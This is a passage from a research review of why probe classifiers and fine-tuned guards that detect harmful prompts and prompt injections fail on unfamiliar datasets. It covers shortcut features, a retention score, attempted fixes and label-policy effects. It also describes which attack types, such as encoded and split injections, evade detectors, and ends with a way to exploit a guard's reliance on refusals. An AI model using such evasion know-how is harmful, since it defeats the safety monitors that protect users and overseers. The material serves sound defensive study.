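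Editing prompts gives more direct evidence about which cues probes use. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one malicious and one benign dataset, so a prompt's source always matched its label. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from those datasets but caught at most 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, an unfamiliar set of harmful requests. They then trained probes on several malicious datasets, one at a time, and had GPT-4o make the malicious prompts harmless without changing their structure, for instance by replacing a bomb with bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these versions as harmless. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of two datasets, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently learned to rely on sentence form, although GPT-4o's own style may have contributed to the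 improvement.

### The retention score

Fomin used a sparse autoencoder to find cues that depend on particular datasets. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given token. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are nonzero at a time. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as role-play.

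Fomin trained a logistic regression on these features with all the datasets, then again with each dataset left out. If w_j is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and w_j(−i) is its weight without dataset i, the retention score is

r_j = min over i of w_j(−i) / w_j.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier, 1.9 without Enron, 1.8 without Mosscap and 0.06 without jayavibhav. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.03. The feature's retention is the lowest ratio, 0.03, so nearly all of its weight depends on jayavibhav. One of the features Fomin found also has a retention of 0.03, for the same reason. A negative ratio means that the weight changed sign.

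Fomin classes a feature as a shortcut if its retention is 0.5 or less. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) count as shortcuts. The share is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. With the cutoff kept at 0.5, it rises to 43% for the top 200 features. For Gemma-3-27B, 44% of the top 50 features count as shortcuts.

The score is best at finding cues peculiar to one source, and it can miss the widely shared ones that several of the audits found. If harmful prompts are commands in ten datasets, a feature for commands will keep its weight whichever dataset is removed, so it will score high even if it doesn't reflect content. A feature can also score low without being a shortcut. Six of the 14 features depend on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all of the password attacks, and even a feature that really detected attempts to extract a password would lose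 its weight when Mosscap was left out.

### Seven attempted fixes

Fomin tried six fixes on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. The table shows the percentage-point change in the overall leave-one-dataset-out result. The changes appear to be in accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the AUROC gap.

| Fix | Change |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training, with the dataset as the domain | +0.4 |
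| Removing the directions that identify the source | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by 1/n, where n is the size of their dataset | −1.0 |
| Weighting examples by 1/√n | −0.5 |
| Giving attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing the labels, within datasets or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Setting 22 low-retention features to zero (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of these methods comes close to closing the gap. The weighting methods unsurprisingly fail, because doubling or halving the weight of every Enron email leaves all of them benign, so the source still predicts the label. Domain-adversarial training had unstable effects, raising accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points in some runs and lowering accuracy on Mosscap by 9.

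Fomin did not test group DRO, which emphasises the worst-performing group, or *Just Train Twice*, which emphasises an early model's errors. None of the seven fixes added new examples, so the results don't cover counterfactual pairs or matched negatives. Those could supply examples the benchmark lacks, such as harmless prompts that come with Mosscap's system prompt.

### Removing the directions that identify a source

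For the second fix in the table, Fomin trained a classifier to name the source from the hidden state and took the 16 main directions, u₁ to u₁₆, in its weights. Each hidden state h then became

h′ = h − Σ (u_k · h) u_k,

which has no component in any of those directions. Fomin trained the attack probe on the result.

Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of attacks sent by email, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed the overall result by only 0.02 points on average, so the large effects depended on which directions were removed. The chosen directions also made up 9.2% of the original probe's weights, compared with 0.4% for random ones, which means the probe had used some of the information that identifies a source.

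Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, explain how such a removal can do damage. They prove that a classifier trained to detect an unwanted concept can also use features of the main task if the two are correlated, even when the concept's own features would suffice. Suppose a hidden state has one number c for content and one number s for source, and the source classifier learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). After removal, only 0.8c − 0.6s is left, so the verdict now depends on the source. An attack with c = 1 and s = 2 scores −0.4 and looks benign, although a probe that used only c would have caught it. Kumar and colleagues also prove that adversarial training can fail similarly, and in their experiments the removal destroyed more useful information when the correlation was stronger.

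Fomin's benchmark has a strong correlation of this kind, so the loss on InjecAgent could come from losing either real evidence or a shortcut that happened to help. All of InjecAgent's prompts are attacks in conversations with tool calls, and none of the five benign datasets consists of such conversations. A probe that flagged every tool call would have scored 100% on InjecAgent. LLMail also contains only attacks, so the gain there may just reflect the new probe flagging more email. It would take harmless prompts in the same formats to tell whether either probe had become better or worse at recognising attacks.

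### Deleting 14 features

Fomin also deleted the 14 low-retention features from the Llama-3.1-8B classifier. The average AUROC on the mixed datasets fell from 0.867 to 0.866, though one dataset gained 2.8 points and another lost 2.4. Fomin argues that other features compensated, because many of them carry overlapping information.

A classifier that had shifted its reliance from one set of cues to another would produce this result. Some of the new cues could be shortcuts too. At the same cutoff, about 86 of the top 200 features have low retention, so about 72 of them remained after the deletion. But the remaining features could also carry real evidence of attacks, or the 14 deleted features could have mattered little. Comparing the other features' weights before and after the deletion would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Fomin does not report that comparison.

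Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. If the 14 features had caused it, deleting them should have raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, but it did not. The overlap between the source directions and the probe's weights is only a correlation. However, the deletion does not rule out shortcuts, since removing a few of many redundant cues would have little effect even if the cues together caused the whole gap. In Alavi's image experiments, editing one of eight redundant shortcuts likewise rarely changed a verdict.

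### Asking the model to classify the prompt

David and Fomin (2026) later found a modest improvement without removing anything. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, they added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to label the input "malicious" or "benign", and read the probe at the end of that instruction. They tested three models on 13 benchmarks, leaving one benchmark out of training each time. To avoid problems with single-label datasets, they ranked each dataset's attacks against the same pool of benign prompts.

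The instruction raised average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. An instruction to label the input "A" or "B" raised it about as much. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, the meaningful labels raised the share of attacks Llama-3.1-8B caught from 31% to 51%, while "A" and "B" lowered it to 23%.

In Gemma-4-12B, the difference between attacks and benign prompts pointed in a different direction for each attack source. Adding an instruction brought these directions close together. As a result, a direction calculated from the other sources separated a new source's attacks from benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.93, up from 0.74. An instruction with no classification task had a similar effect. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe now detects harm itself or that the gap has closed.

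### A dataset with balanced positions

Akhi addressed the problem in the training data. Most prompts in the dataset consist of a task, such as summarising, and a quoted document. An extra instruction appears either inside the quoted text or after it, and can be malicious or harmless in either place. A malicious one might ask for the system prompt, while a harmless one might ask a colleague to correct a due date or ask the model to keep its reply short. A rule that flags every instruction inside the quoted text is right only 54.4% of the time. Akhi also used "ignore", "override" and similar verbs in benign instructions, and added harmless questions about things like ignoring whitespace in code.

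Akhi withheld three types of attack from training: encoded text, instructions split into parts, and a handful of attacks in other languages. On the resulting test, Akhi's detector was 75.5% accurate, while ProtectAI v2, which had not trained on this dataset, was 93.6% accurate. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the main groups of prompts.

| Test prompts | Akhi's detector | ProtectAI v2 |
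|---|---|---|
| Encoded attacks (withheld) | 18.2 | 100.0 |
| Split attacks (withheld) | 88.1 | 99.4 |
| Attacks inside the quoted text | 100.0 | 78.9 |
| Attacks after the quoted text | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| Benign instructions inside the quoted text | 78.5 | 95.7 |
| Benign instructions after the quoted text | 100.0 | 100.0 |

ProtectAI v2's lead comes mostly from encoded attacks, and the test contains no harmless encoded prompts. Akhi's separate set of unfamiliar encodings and split formats includes both attacks and harmless prompts, with 50 prompts in each group.

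| Detector | Encoded attacks caught | Encoded benign passed | Split attacks caught | Split benign passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhi's, types withheld | 23.3 | 92.0 | 96.0 | 76.7 |
| Akhi's, 24 attacks added | 96.0 | 9.3 | 100.0 | 35.3 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 98.0 | 12.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 |

For encoded text, the average of the two percentages is between 53% and 58% for all three detectors, where guessing would give 50%. None of them can really tell encoded attacks from harmless encoded text, and ProtectAI v2 looks better on the first test because it flags nearly all encoded text. It does much better on split text, averaging 94%. Adding the 24 attacks lowered the average for Akhi's detector on split text from 86% to 68%.

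Akhi did not train a detector on an unbalanced version of the dataset, so the benefit of balancing positions is unknown. The detector still made more mistakes on benign instructions inside the quoted text than after it, but the two kinds of instruction also differ in content. It did far worse on 60 injections from a public dataset, catching 22.2% of them, while ProtectAI v2 caught 36.7%.

### Fine-tuned guards, label policies and attackers

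Fomin's classifiers are linear probes on unchanged models, whereas most guard developers fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning can create new features or suppress old ones, so the seven fixes might work differently on a fine-tuned guard. Repeating the study with fine-tuned guards would take a lot of compute, because each dataset left out requires another round of training.

Fine-tuned guards also have trouble with unfamiliar data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public benchmark prompts to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. The new prompts disguised harmful requests in professional language, so they were probably harder as well as less familiar. Liu found almost no correlation (0.01) between the rankings of 15 released detectors on BIPIA and their rankings on AgentDojo.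 Neither evaluation controlled what the guards had trained on, so neither can show how much leaving a dataset out of training affects performance.

Disagreements over labels can also lower a score on an unfamiliar dataset. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of several benchmarks against one common policy. Some labels contradicted the policy, often because the benchmark's makers had defined harm differently. The leave-one-dataset-out evaluation in *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) includes a search for near-identical prompts with conflicting labels in different datasets.

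Differences in labelling policy can change scores by as much as the gaps Fomin found. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial", and users can count such prompts as either unsafe or safe. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), counting them as unsafe gives the 8-billion-parameter version an F1 of 91.4 on Aegis and 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. Counting them as safe lowers the Aegis score to 76.0 and raises the OpenAI score to 81.3. A guard trained to match one dataset's policy could therefore lose many points on another without relying on any shortcut.

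Leave-one-dataset-out results can also be too optimistic. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them benign, had exact duplicates in another dataset, so some benign test prompts also appeared in the training data. If several datasets come from the same generator, a classifier can learn that generator's style from the training datasets and use it to classify prompts in the one left out.

An attacker can try many versions of a prompt and keep the one that works, so Fomin treats tests against adaptive attacks as a separate requirement. A cue that causes few errors on existing datasets can still be a serious weakness. For example, refusals hardly ever accompany harmful instructions in the data that Feng and colleagues audited, so testing on a left-out dataset would not expose a guard's reliance on refusals. An attacker could exploit that reliance by asking the protected model to begin its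 answer with an apology.
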